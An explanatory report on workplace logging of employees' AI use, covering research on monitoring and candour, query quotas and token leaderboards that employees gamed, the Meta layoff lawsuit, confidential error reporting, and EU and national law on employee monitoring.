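The early version of Ravid and colleagues' meta-analysis points in a similar direction. It compared monitoring by the purpose workers were given. Task performance had a correlation of 0.20 with monitoring for safety or administration, 0.08 with monitoring to appraise performance, and −0.05 with monitoring that was given no clear purpose. The last figure is too close to zero to count as harm. Each category contained only 8 to 11 studies, and the margins of error overlap. Siegel and colleagues made a similar comparison and found the differences too uncertain to interpret.

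An AI log can easily become monitoring without a clear purpose. The company switches it on because the product offers it and someone might need the records one day. That may be a sensible decision, but the company will struggle to tell the claims handler what it will do with her question about the manager.

The evidence is stronger for workers' attitudes. Openness about monitoring correlated at 0.24 with attitudes such as job satisfaction and a sense of fairness. Control over how and when monitoring took place had the same correlation, while invasiveness correlated at −0.17. The final version also found better attitudes where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive.

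Better attitudes do not necessarily mean less stress. Ravid and colleagues found only two studies that tested whether openness affected stress, too few to analyse. Kalischko and Riedl list five studies in which announcing the monitoring fully reduced its effect on stress. An announcement may therefore help, but it could also remind people of monitoring they had forgotten about. Employers often have a legal duty to tell staff about monitoring anyway.

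A more recent survey seems to support monitoring of almost any kind. Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025), in *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees' Job Performance*, questioned 223 employees in China's internet finance industry twice between April and June 2024. Monitoring meant to develop employees went with better performance, as the researchers expected. So did monitoring meant to prevent misconduct, which they had expected to go with worse performance. In both cases, this was partly because employees who reported more monitoring also had more confidence in their abilities.

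This is weak evidence that monitoring made anyone better at their job. The employees rated their own performance by agreeing or disagreeing with statements such as "My work efficiency is very high". They also rated the monitoring, and one statement was that the company used it to help them work better. Someone who is content at work may agree with all of these statements. A manager at the company helped distribute the questionnaire, which could have made people less willing to admit that they worked slowly.

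### Sensitive searches after 2013

None of these studies measured what people avoid asking when they think someone may see the question. The closest evidence from outside the workplace comes from the months after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents about US government mass surveillance.

Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda, fell after the disclosures. He concluded that people had become afraid to read about lawful but sensitive subjects. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used Google's data on the popularity of 282 search terms in 11 countries. They had people rate how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the US government or embarrass them in front of others. In the United States, searches fell mainly for terms that seemed likely to cause trouble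 with the government. In other countries, searches also fell for personally sensitive terms.

Interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had drawn attention to the subject only weeks before the disclosures, so some of the decline might have happened anyway. Comparing sensitive terms with ordinary ones helps, but it cannot rule out the effect of news that changed interest only in the sensitive ones. Neither study could follow individuals. Some people may have stopped looking for the information, while others may have found it through a different website or a service that hid their identity.

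Fear of the state might have a stronger effect than fear of a manager, because a government can imprison people and an employer can't. But the chance that an official would look at one person's Wikipedia history was tiny, whereas the claims handler's employer knows her name, decides her pay and could search her conversations in an afternoon. A lesser threat than prison could be enough to make her leave out the sentence about losing her temper.

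She can also ask the same question from a personal account on her own phone, an alternative that many people searching the web in 2013 did not think they had. The company's log will then contain one fewer sensitive question, even though she still asked it.

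## How employees use AI when the use is visible to the employer

People may use AI less if someone with power over their career can see how much they rely on it, even when the AI would improve their work. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) tested this with 450 American freelancers hired through Upwork, an online marketplace for short jobs. Each earned $10 for sorting 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. After choosing a category, they saw the recommendation of an AI that was right 85% of the time. If it differed from their answer, they could keep theirs or switch.

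The freelancers were also competing for a second job at twice the pay, and knew that an HR specialist's feedback would influence who got it. For one group, the specialist saw only how often each person's final answers were right. For everyone else, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the freelancers knew that the specialist had been told to consider only how accurate they would be if they repeated the task with the same help, so they had no obvious reason to turn down good advice.

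The workers whose reliance was visible still switched to the AI's answer less often, on 26.2% of the images compared with 30.5% in the private group. Their final accuracy was also lower, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. Over 50 images, that is about two fewer switches and one or two more mistakes.

The workers whose reliance on the AI was visible did not make up for following less of its advice. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They also seem to have been no better than chance at choosing which extra advice to reject. When Almog took the private group's results and cancelled 14% of their switches to the AI's answer at random, the AI's contribution to that group's accuracy fell from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost the same as the visible group's 20.3.

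### Why the freelancers held back

After the task, Almog let each worker choose one sentence for the public feedback on their Upwork profile, praising their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgement. In the private group, 11.9% chose confidence, compared with 25.8% of the other workers, who were told before choosing that the feedback would also show whether they had relied on AI more or less than average. Almog concludes that people fear that relying heavily on AI makes them look unsure of their own judgement.

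The instructions may have encouraged this fear by warning the second group that heavy reliance might concern future employers. But the warning did not suggest that confidence would address that concern better than skill or effort. About 30% of these workers also asked Almog to leave the comparison out of their feedback, so many evidently thought it could hurt them.

Half of the workers whose reliance on AI was visible also read that the HR specialist knew they all had a strong record on Upwork. This reassurance made no measurable difference, although Almog had expected it to help.

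| What the HR specialist saw | Images on which workers switched to the AI's answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 30.5% | 79.1% |
| Accuracy and reliance on AI | 26.5% | 76.3% |
| Accuracy and reliance on AI, with reassurance about the workers' record | 25.9% | 76.5% |

Workers often said afterwards that the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, and that they had used less AI to try to meet them. A manager could have the same effect by telling the claims handler that everyone knows how good she is.

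The workers were probably right to expect a penalty, because they imposed one themselves. Almog asked 93 of them to score other workers and paid them more if the person they were matched with did well. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a score by about one point, while an extra percentage point of reliance on AI lowered it by 0.36. Three more switches to the AI's answer therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did.

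Almog thinks the effect could be larger in ordinary jobs, where employees are less sure what counts in their evaluation. It could also be smaller, because the claims handler's manager has known her work for years, while a stranger who sees two numbers has little else to judge a freelancer by. Sorting blurred images is also very different from handling claims, and the specialist saw only how often people followed the AI, not what they typed. The experiment therefore shows that a visible count can discourage people from using good advice, but not whether the handler would stop asking the AI about her manager if she knew her employer kept the text.

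### A company that required 200 queries a month

In 2025, a large medical-device company in China penalized employees for using AI too little. On 1 March it opened an internal AI assistant to everyone outside production, about 5,000 people including sales staff and engineers, but only 14.8% had tried it by the end of the month. The company then required all of them to send at least 200 queries a month. Employees who fell short received a warning the first time and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, for repeated failures.

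*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that 59.1% of the employees had used the assistant at least once by the end of June. The rest had never sent a query, despite the threat of a fine. The requirement probably caused much of the increase in use, but the study cannot prove this because it took effect everywhere at once.

Many of the others sent just enough queries. Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. Each working day in the first half of the month accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, compared with 7% or 8% for each of the last few days.

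The company's system stored the text of every query, and the researchers found that 31% were personal, unrelated to work or exact copies of something the same person had already asked that month. The repeats were concentrated near the monthly deadline, which suggests that many were filler, though some people may have repeated a question in the hope of a better answer. The true share of filler could also be higher than 31%, because repeats with even one word changed were not counted.

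In July, headquarters halved the target after complaints that 200 queries took too much time. Some branches treated the memo announcing the change as a new rule, and others treated it as a suggestion. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched immediately, eight switched later in the year, and 15 were still enforcing the old target in December. Because the branches did not all switch at once, the researchers could compare employees under the two targets in the same month.

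The lower target reduced the average employee's total by about 29 queries a month, of which about 26 were repeated or off-task. Useful queries fell by fewer than three, which could easily be chance, and the number that the researchers rated most relevant to work rose by 11 or 12. Monthly sales rose by 7% among the roughly 500 salespeople whose results the researchers could see.

The evidence for the change in queries is stronger than the evidence for the change in sales. The sales figures came from only eight branches, and the rise could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. If a pointless query takes a minute, dropping 26 of them saves less than half an hour a month, which seems too little to explain a 7% rise. Gong and colleagues suggest that salespeople may also have used the assistant better, or lost less selling time to the end-of-month rush. Their data cannot distinguish between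 these explanations.

The company could have discovered without reading any queries that employees were filling a quota. A metadata log would show both the cluster at exactly 200 and the rush before the deadline. The company needed the text of the queries only to measure how much of the use was filler. Headquarters lowered the target because of the complaints alone, without looking at the metadata or the text.

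### Why a visible count can push use down or up

Almog's freelancers thought that relying on AI would count against them, while the medical-device company punished people for using it too little. Almog's model of a worker's decision covers both situations. In the model, she switches to the AI's answer whenever her confidence in her own is below a cutoff:

cutoff = κ − λ

Here κ is the chance that the AI is right, and λ is the penalty, measured in accuracy, that the employee expects for relying on it. If nobody can see whether she relies on it, λ is 0, so with an AI that is right 85% of the time, she should switch to its answer whenever she is less than 85% sure of her own.

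If she expects the penalty that the returning workers imposed, λ is 0.36 and her cutoff falls to 49%. Her accuracy suffers because she will keep an answer that she thinks has a 60% chance of being right, although the AI's answer has an 85% chance. If her employer rewards reliance instead, λ is negative. At −0.10, her cutoff rises to 95%, and her accuracy also suffers because she will give up an answer she is 90% sure of for one that is right 85% of the time.

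The query requirement probably harmed decisions less than the model would predict, because an employee could send a query and ignore the answer. Queries were also easy to fake, whereas Almog's freelancers could raise their reliance score only by changing an answer, and the specialist could see whether their answers were right. The study of the medical-device company had no comparable measure, for most employees, of whether the assistant improved their work.

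An employee can face both pressures at once. Suppose the claims handler's company sets a target for AI use, while her manager thinks good claims handlers don't need help. She could meet the target with harmless requests to reword emails, and do the difficult work without AI or with an assistant on her own phone. She would then appear in the company's figures as an enthusiastic user, even though she gets almost no benefit from the company's assistant.

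### Leaderboards at Amazon and Meta

Some technology companies measure AI use in tokens, the pieces of text that AI models process, each about four characters of English. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, May 2026) cited a Financial Times report that Amazon employees were running AI on trivial tasks to climb an internal leaderboard. Amazon had told them that their token counts would not affect performance reviews, but several worried that managers were watching anyway.

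Amazon's employees had some reason to doubt the promise that their AI usage numbers would be kept out of reviews. The company wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI tools every week, according to Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026). One employee told 404 Media about cheating on the leaderboard after managers said they weren't using AI enough.

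Amazon shut the leaderboard down the same month. Employees had created it under the name Kirorank, according to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, although Human Resources Director attributes it to Amazon. Amazon's official explanation was that the board had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use, but several employees suspected that the cheating and the cost were bigger reasons. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, reported in October that Amazon had issued new guidance asking engineers to embrace AI but also to recognise when it does not help. Amazon still counts AI use, however. Tilo (2026) covered the same guidance in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*.

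A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which ranked the top 250 AI users among more than 85,000 staff and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that some employees left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals. The top user used 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which Munis calculated could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million. The leaderboard's creator took it down two days after the press reported on it. Meta had a separate official dashboard for its software engineers.

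Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, has defended heavy AI use, saying that his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result. That may well be true of this engineer, whose work Bosworth could judge directly. But the same total on a leaderboard could belong to someone who left an agent running overnight for no purpose.

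### The lawsuit over Meta's layoffs

In July 2026, 26 of the roughly 8,000 employees whom Meta had chosen to lay off sued the company. All 26 had taken medical, parental or family leave. According to ABC News' *26 Meta employees sue* (2026), they claim that Meta used token-usage dashboards and keystroke monitoring, among other data, to help decide whom to lay off. Employees can't use tokens while on leave, so the plaintiffs argue that these systems recorded their absence as poor performance.

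Meta denies this. In a sworn statement, one of its HR directors said people had made the decisions, using neutral criteria such as job level, tenure, specialised skills and past performance ratings. Sellers (2026), in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, reported that Judge William Orrick refused to halt the layoffs while the dispute went to arbitration. He found that the plaintiffs had raised "serious questions" but had not shown they were likely to win. He could still grant a longer-lasting order after seeing more evidence about Meta's criteria, according to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*.

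Meta's account does not entirely rule out the plaintiffs' claim about AI use. The plaintiffs also say that performance reviews depended partly on how far employees had adopted AI (Carrier Management, 2026). If so, a manager who chose people by their past ratings, without ever opening a token dashboard, could still have selected against those who used less AI. The court has not established whether this happened.

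When a company counts prompts, taking leave lowers an employee's total. A claims handler who normally sends 5,000 prompts a year would send about 3,750 in a year when she took three months of sick leave. She would look less willing to use AI than a colleague who worked the same way all year. Dividing the total by days worked would correct for her absence, but not for the time she may need to catch up when she returns.

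### What people admit, and to whom

You can tell little from usage counts about how candid employees are in their prompts. Neither study could compare logged prompts with unlogged ones, because the specialist in Almog's study never saw any text and the medical-device company in the other study stored every query throughout.

To test directly how visibility affects employees' use of AI, researchers would tell a random half of a company's employees that their employer keeps the text of their prompts, and promise the other half that it does not. This would be difficult. The researchers would need to read both groups' prompts to compare them, so they would have to store the second group's text where the employer could not reach it, and the employees would have to believe this. The researchers would also need to know what each group typed into personal accounts. Otherwise, they could conclude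 that employees had stopped asking about something when they were asking another chatbot instead.

At the medical-device company, employees sent many personal and off-task queries to a system that kept every word, which hints that recording alone may not stop people from typing things unrelated to work. They may not have known their queries were kept, or may have assumed, correctly, that headquarters was interested only in the total. But questions typed to fill a quota are unlikely to reveal much, and someone willing to ask the company's assistant for a joke might still not mention a health problem.

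In interviews during a company's AI pilot, Rivera Jimenez and colleagues found that employees think about who might be watching. The researchers argue that tools like Copilot could bring surveillance by algorithm, familiar from platform work such as food delivery, into ordinary companies. Interviews like these can reveal a reason employees hold back, but they cannot measure how many questions employees decided not to ask.

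Workers can be very frank with an AI system when the conversation is not meant for their employer. *The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) analysed 1,250 conversations in which an AI interviewer asked people about their use of AI at work. The participants came from crowdworking websites and had agreed to the publication of their transcripts. Many described using AI to conceal things from the people they worked with. One software developer "had AI do all the work" on a project while appearing to lead it.

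The researchers used an AI model to classify the transcripts and checked a sample by hand. In 30.4% of the transcripts, they found signs that AI could hide a worker's uncertainty from others. In 93.2% of those cases, the worker gave the impression of being certain or let others assume it, while in 1.8% the worker tried to avoid it. Workers were much more careful about whether they could vouch for the content. More of them described precautions, such as checking references, than described letting doubtful content through.

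These figures probably overstate how deliberate the concealment was. The researchers counted workers who merely allowed a false impression, and the 30.4% includes conversations that only hinted at the issue. Crowdworkers who volunteer for an interview about AI may also be unusually comfortable talking about it.

The interviews nevertheless point to a problem for employers who keep content logs. When the claims handler asks the assistant what a policy term means, her colleagues see only a confident letter to the client, but the log gives her employer a written record of her uncertainty.

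A manager could use the same record to help a claims handler. Van Nuenen and colleagues point out that colleagues often offer guidance when they see someone hesitate, and that AI can remove this signal. If ten claims handlers keep asking the AI about the same policy term, the company should probably explain it better. But if the manager brings up one handler's questions at her next review, she and her colleagues will have good reason to stop asking such questions in the logged tool.

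### What surveys can show about hidden use

Nirschl and colleagues surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT for work. Those with greater privacy concerns used it less often and for fewer purposes, especially if their organisation had no policy on AI. People at organisations with a policy used it for a wider range of tasks. This may be because clear rules make people more comfortable, or because organisations keen on AI are more likely to write a policy.

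The survey dates from around the beginning of 2024, when few companies had their own version of ChatGPT. Respondents who worried about privacy may have been thinking more of OpenAI, hackers or advertisers than of their employers. The survey covered only people who used ChatGPT, so it missed anyone whose concerns had kept them from using it at all.

Surveys may undercount AI use. Almog cites a study by Ling, Kale and Imas, which found that people under-reported their AI use even in a university survey with little at stake, because they wanted to make a good impression. Employees surveyed by their own company have more to lose, so they may under-report more.

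Harmonic Security's browser data showed a lot of work on personal accounts, but this does not prove that employees were hiding it. An employee may use a personal account because it is already open or because the company's assistant is worse. An employer that assumes everyone on a personal account is avoiding the log could respond with more monitoring when it needs a better assistant.

### How a log can improve while the problem gets worse

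Suppose that staff at the claims handler's company send 200,000 prompts a day, and 2,000 of them contain client details that should not be there. The company announces that it will search the logs for such details. Employees then move half of these 2,000 prompts, and 2% of the others, to chatbots on their own phones. These figures are invented.

The assistant still receives about 195,000 prompts a day, only 2.5% fewer than before. Prompts with forbidden client details have fallen by half, to 1,000 a day. The security team could reasonably mistake this for a success, but employees are now sending client details 1,000 times a day to outside services, where the company has no contract to protect the data and no record of what it has lost.

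If employees had instead removed the details from those 1,000 prompts, the count in the company's log would be the same. To tell the two cases apart, the company would need information from outside the log, such as network traffic or an anonymous survey, and even these would miss much of what people do on private phones.

The people who remain in the log are also a poor sample of those who break the rules. Anyone planning to steal a client list will probably avoid the company's assistant, and cautious employees with embarrassing questions may too. A search of the log will then mostly find people who were careless or never read the announcement. If the company disciplines them, their colleagues may conclude that it is safer to avoid the approved tool.

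The handler also loses some protection if she moves her work elsewhere. If she used her phone to make the summary with the wrong date, the company's log would have no record that could clear her. She would have to produce the conversation herself and so admit that she had given a client's file to an unapproved chatbot, and she might prefer to take the blame for the date.

### Confidential error reporting in aviation

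Aviation has long dealt with a similar problem. A pilot who makes a dangerous mistake may be the only person who knows about it, and can lose their licence by admitting it. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report such mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aviation, pays for the system, but the space agency NASA has run it since 1976. NASA has no power to punish pilots, and it removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns.

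A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can usually avoid an FAA penalty, even if the agency finds out about the violation in another way. This protection covers unintentional mistakes but not crimes or accidents, and a pilot with a recent violation cannot rely on it.

An employer could use the same basic idea. If the claims handler pastes a medical report into a personal chatbot, she could tell someone outside her line of management, who would agree not to give her name to her manager or start disciplinary proceedings over an honest mistake. The company would learn about a leak that its logs could not show. It could still investigate deliberate theft and keep searching its logs for other incidents.

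This would probably require more than a friendly announcement. Amazon's employees doubted a promise about their reviews, and people with more serious mistakes to admit have more reason for doubt. The aviation reporting system is easier to trust because NASA is independent, whereas a company's privacy officer and the handler's manager work for the same employer. An outside firm could receive the reports, although employees might still doubt its independence if their employer pays it.

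Confidentiality is also harder to preserve in an office than in aviation. A pilot's report about a confusing runway sign is useful without the pilot's name, the airline or the date. But if an employee leaks a client's medical report to a chatbot, the company needs to know which client and which chatbot in order to help. If only one employee handles that client's claims, removing her name from the incident report will not hide who made the mistake.

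## Legal limits on monitoring employees

Whether a manager may bring up an employee's logged AI questions at a performance review depends largely on where the employee works. In the European Union, a company needs a legal justification for keeping the log and must check that justification again before using the log for a new purpose. In most of the United States, telling staff about the log is usually enough.

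### A prompt log under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable person. For example, if a company keeps the text of every prompt and response for a year to investigate data leaks and trace mistakes, the law still covers employees' prompts even if the company replaces their names with codes that an authorised person can reverse (pseudonymisation).

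The company needs one of six legal bases to log employees' use of AI. Consent rarely works, because it counts only if people give it freely, and an employee may fear for her job if she refuses. The EU's data protection authorities concluded in a 2017 opinion that employees are almost never in a position to consent freely. Consent would also be impractical, because an employee with something to hide could withdraw it at any time and leave a gap in the log.

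A private company will usually rely on its legitimate interests instead. It must have a lawful aim, the log must be necessary for that aim, and the employees' interests must not outweigh it. Preventing leaks and correcting errors are clearly lawful aims, so most of the argument concerns the other two conditions. (A public body like Eindhoven's council cannot use this basis for its official tasks and has to find one in the laws that govern it.)

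Whether a company needs to keep the text of employees' AI conversations depends on what it wants to find out. If metadata would show who uploaded a client's file, the company can't justify keeping the text for that purpose. It does need the text to find out where a wrong date in a claim summary came from. That is a stronger reason to keep the claims department's conversations about clients than to keep the marketing department's conversations, because marketing doesn't handle claims files.

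The balance between the two sides' interests depends partly on what employees could reasonably expect. A company that has encouraged staff to ask the assistant anything, and mentioned the log only in a long policy document, has a weaker case than one that puts a notice beside the text box. The handler can also object to the logging for reasons specific to her situation. The company must then stop, unless it has compelling reasons to continue or needs the data for a legal claim.

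Purpose limitation is the rule that data collected for one stated purpose may not be used for an incompatible one. If the company told staff that the log was for investigating leaks and errors, the manager should not search it to see how often the handler needs help with grammar. The rule is harder to apply when an investigator looking for a leak finds a threat against a colleague. The company would have to consider how closely the new use relates to the old one, what the employee could expect and what might happen to her. It could avoid some of these questions by listing performance reviews as a purpose from the start, but it would then have to show that reading prompts is necessary for reviewing performance, which is much harder.

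The GDPR also requires minimisation, which means collecting no more data than the purpose requires. Similarly, the company may keep data only as long as the purpose requires, so it needs a reason to keep the text for a year, such as evidence that most clients who complain do so within 12 months. "We might need it one day" is a poor reason, because it would justify keeping anything forever.

Before logging starts, the company must tell employees what it collects, why, on what legal basis, who receives the data and how long it keeps them. It cannot rely on the AI provider's help pages to do this. A good notice would also explain what employees are likely to get wrong, such as whether deleting a chat also deletes the company's copy.

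A company must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks and how to reduce them, when its plans are likely to put people's rights at high risk. The EU's data protection authorities list nine warning signs and generally expect an assessment when two are present. A full-text log has at least two, since it monitors people systematically and those people depend on the company for their income. If the risk is still high after the company has done what it can to reduce it, the company must consult the regulator before starting.

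Employees can ask for a copy of their data, normally within a month. The handler might use the log to prove that the assistant supplied the wrong date. This right also makes long retention expensive, because someone may have to check each prompt before the company hands it over. A year of her use comes to 5,000 prompts, many of which name clients or colleagues. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed making it easier to refuse requests made for reasons other than protecting one's data. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the GDPR changes proposed in the same package were still under negotiation after the EU adopted its AI amendments in July 2026.

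### Health, union membership and other people in the log

The GDPR gives extra protection to some kinds of data, including health and trade union membership. To process these, the company needs an exception from a separate list in addition to a legitimate interest. The handler's remark that she has been sleeping badly could count as health data, and a draft email to her union representative would reveal her membership.

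One exception allows the use of such data for legal claims. It would help the company if the handler sued over her manager's conduct and her prompts were relevant. It's a much weaker justification for keeping every employee's remarks about health in case one of them sues. National employment law may provide another exception, but usually only for data that the employer needs in order to meet an obligation.

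In a 2023 case about Meta's collection of users' data, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, one sensitive item can bring the whole set under the stricter rule. Applied literally to a prompt log, this would be a serious problem for any employer that records everything. An employer could reply that Meta wanted the data for advertising, while the insurer never asked for the remark about sleep. That distinction is reasonable, but the insurer would still have the remark, and it could have expected staff to write about their health sometimes.

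Clients, colleagues and the manager also have rights over what employees type about them. The company would normally have to tell them that it holds their data, unless doing so would take disproportionate effort. An insurer can probably inform clients through its general privacy notice. The manager's rights are harder to handle, because he could ask for a copy of everything his staff have written about him. The company would have to weigh his request against his staff's privacy, and it would be hard to justify giving him the handler's question about how to deal with him.

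Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the GDPR's basic principles. They can also order it to stop logging.

### Bărbulescu v Romania

The leading European case on reading employees' messages began in 2007, when a private company in Bucharest dismissed Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer. He had set up a Yahoo Messenger account at the company's request to answer customers. Before dismissing him, the company recorded his messages for just over a week and confronted him with a 45-page transcript that included intimate messages to his brother and his fiancée. The company's rules banned private use of work computers, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

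The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against the 46 countries of the Council of Europe, at first sided with Romania. In September 2017 its Grand Chamber reversed that decision, finding by eleven votes to six that Romania had violated the employee's right to respect for his private life and correspondence, according to SCL's *Employee Monitoring* (2017). Ropes & Gray's *The European Court of Human Rights sets out criteria for lawful monitoring* (2017) explains that the Romanian courts had failed to strike a fair balance between his rights and the company's interest in running smoothly. They had not established whether the company warned him in advance that it might read his messages. He knew that private use was forbidden, but that did not count as a warning that he might be monitored.

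The Grand Chamber listed six matters for national courts to examine. The table applies them to two policies for the handler's company. Under one, reviewers may read anyone's prompts at any time. Under the other, software scans every prompt, and a reviewer opens the text only after an alert.

| What a court should examine | Reviewers may read everything | Reviewers open text only after an alert |
|---|---|---|
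| Clear notice in advance | Possible, if staff know that people may read every prompt | Possible, if staff know what the software looks for and what happens after an alert |
| How much the employer monitors, for how long, and how many people see the results | All text, with no limit | Software processes all text, but reviewers see only part of it |
| The reasons, which must be stronger for reading content than for recording its flow | A general wish to prevent misuse | A specific sign of misuse, if the detector is accurate |
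| Less intrusive ways to reach the same aim | The alert policy is one | Metadata, or a warning to the employee before she sends the prompt |
| Consequences for the employee | Anything a reviewer finds could lead to discipline | The company can limit action to the subject of the alert |
| Safeguards | Hard to design, because reading needs no trigger | A second person can approve each opening and record the reason |

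The first policy would probably fail even with perfect notice, because the company has an obvious alternative and no particular reason to suspect most of the people whose prompts it reads. The alert policy is much easier to defend, though that depends on how accurate its detector is. If fewer than 1 alert in 100 is right, as in the earlier example, an alert gives the company little reason to suspect the handler, and a court could fairly ask why the company did not run a second check before opening her conversations.

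Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled similarly in 2017. An employer had installed software that recorded a programmer's every keystroke, and the court refused to let the employer use the results because the employer had no concrete suspicion of a crime or other serious misconduct when the recording began.

In 2019 the European Court of Human Rights applied much the same criteria to a Spanish supermarket that had filmed its cashiers with hidden cameras after large unexplained losses. The court found no violation, because the manager had good reason to suspect serious theft and the filming lasted only ten days. An employer with evidence that someone is stealing the client list may therefore be able to read that person's prompts without a specific warning.

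These judgments bind countries rather than companies. The European Court of Human Rights (2020) says in its Q&A on the Bărbulescu case that other member states may change their systems to avoid similar findings against them. The handler would rely on the criteria in a national court, which decides how much weight to give each one.

### Works councils in Germany and France

A German works council is a body that employees elect to represent them, separately from any union. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, it has a right of co-determination over technical equipment designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court interprets "designed to" broadly, so that it covers any equipment that can monitor people, whatever the employer intends. In 2022 the court treated Microsoft 365 as such equipment.

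Co-determination is much stronger than consultation because the employer cannot go ahead alone. If the two sides disagree, a conciliation board decides. The handler's works council could therefore demand a shorter retention period, a rule that two people must approve each opening of the text, or a ban on using prompts in performance reviews. The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2024 that employers and works councils cannot agree on less protection than the GDPR requires.

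On 16 January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court considered a dispute over employees' use of ChatGPT. According to Fingerle and Schubert (2024), a global medical technology manufacturer had let employees voluntarily use ChatGPT and similar tools at work, through private accounts and at their own expense, and had published guidelines on its intranet. The works council asked for a temporary injunction to prohibit the use of these tools and remove the guidelines.

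The court refused. Loschelder's *ArbG Hamburg* (2024) notes that the company had supplied no AI system of its own and had no access to what employees typed into their private accounts. OpenAI might record the conversations, but the employer could not use those records to monitor anyone. Bird & Bird report that the court saw no risk of surveillance, because employees used the tool voluntarily and only through a browser. The court also rejected the council's claims to a say over rules of conduct and health protection.

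If the same manufacturer had bought ChatGPT Enterprise, an administrator could have exported the conversations, and the main reason for the decision would not have applied. The same would probably be true if it had installed a browser extension that copied prompts from private accounts. The ruling came from a court of first instance in an urgent procedure, so other courts may rule differently. It also gives employers an incentive to leave staff on private accounts, where client data is at greater risk, because they can then avoid negotiating.

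In France, companies with at least 50 employees must inform and consult the social and economic committee elected by their staff before introducing new technology or any means of monitoring employees. The committee gives an opinion and has no veto, but in February 2025 a court in Nanterre suspended a company's new AI tools because the company had started a pilot before the committee had finished its work. French law also forbids employers to collect information about an employee through a system they have not told her about.

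### Two French fines

In December 2023 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon France Logistique, which runs Amazon's French warehouses, €32 million, one of Europe's largest fines for monitoring workers. The company used data from workers' handheld scanners to measure their speed and pauses. One indicator flagged anyone who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, which Amazon treated as a sign of carelessness. Others recorded interruptions of one to ten minutes and periods of ten minutes or more when a scanner was idle.

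The CNIL accepted that Amazon needed to manage its warehouses closely, but thought it excessive to measure breaks so precisely that workers might have to justify each one. It also objected to Amazon keeping every worker's figures for 31 days. Amazon called the conclusions factually incorrect and reserved the right to appeal, so the amount it finally owed may differ from the regulator's €32 million fine.

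An agent's log can contain similar measurements. If the handler approves a change two seconds after she is asked, her company can treat this as carelessness, much as Amazon did with fast scans. Checking the timing of one approval after an error in a client's record is easy to justify, but scoring every employee's approvals all day looks more like the monitoring that the CNIL punished.

In a smaller case, closer to office work, the CNIL fined a property company €40,000 in December 2024, partly for using software that took regular screenshots and counted time without keyboard or mouse activity as time not worked. Employees may have been in a meeting or on the telephone then. The handler's manager would make the same mistake if he assumed she was at lunch for the whole 95-minute gap in her agent's log.

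### When log analysis is high-risk under the EU AI Act

The GDPR covers a log whether or not the company uses AI to analyse it. The EU's AI Act adds duties for some software that analyses logs. It treats an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to make decisions about promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits, or, as Freshfields put it, "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of people at work.

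Under this rule, using a model to grade the handler's competence from her prompts is almost certainly high-risk, but storing the prompts or running a simple search for card numbers is not. The Act has exemptions for AI systems with a minor role, such as a narrow procedural task, but not for systems that profile people.

Security tools are harder to categorise. A classifier that blocks medical reports examines the text without evaluating the person who typed it. The risk scores in Microsoft's insider-risk tool seem much more like evaluations of behaviour, even though their purpose is security. The Commission's guidelines on such questions were still in draft in July 2026, according to Paul Weiss.

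An employer can also make a system high-risk by changing its purpose. If the manager gives a general-purpose assistant a year of his team's prompts and asks it to rank the employees, the company may take on the legal duties of the system's provider, which are much heavier than a customer's.

Since February 2025, the Act has also banned AI systems that infer employees' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Typing rhythm can count as biometric data, but the Commission says in its guidelines on the ban that the wording of a text does not. A tool that detected the handler's stress from her typing rhythm would therefore be illegal, while one that used the wording of her text would have to comply with the high-risk rules and the GDPR.

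According to the text of the Act published by Mishcon de Reya, an employer must tell staff and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them. This duty is modest because a company could meet it without explaining how the system scores anyone. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires that people be told when such a system assists in decisions about them, and that competent humans oversee it. The European Commission's *Recital 92* leaves existing national duties to consult workers in place, so German works councils keep their stronger rights.

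These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for employment systems. White & Case explain that the delay gives businesses time to apply technical standards and guidelines, many of which do not exist yet.

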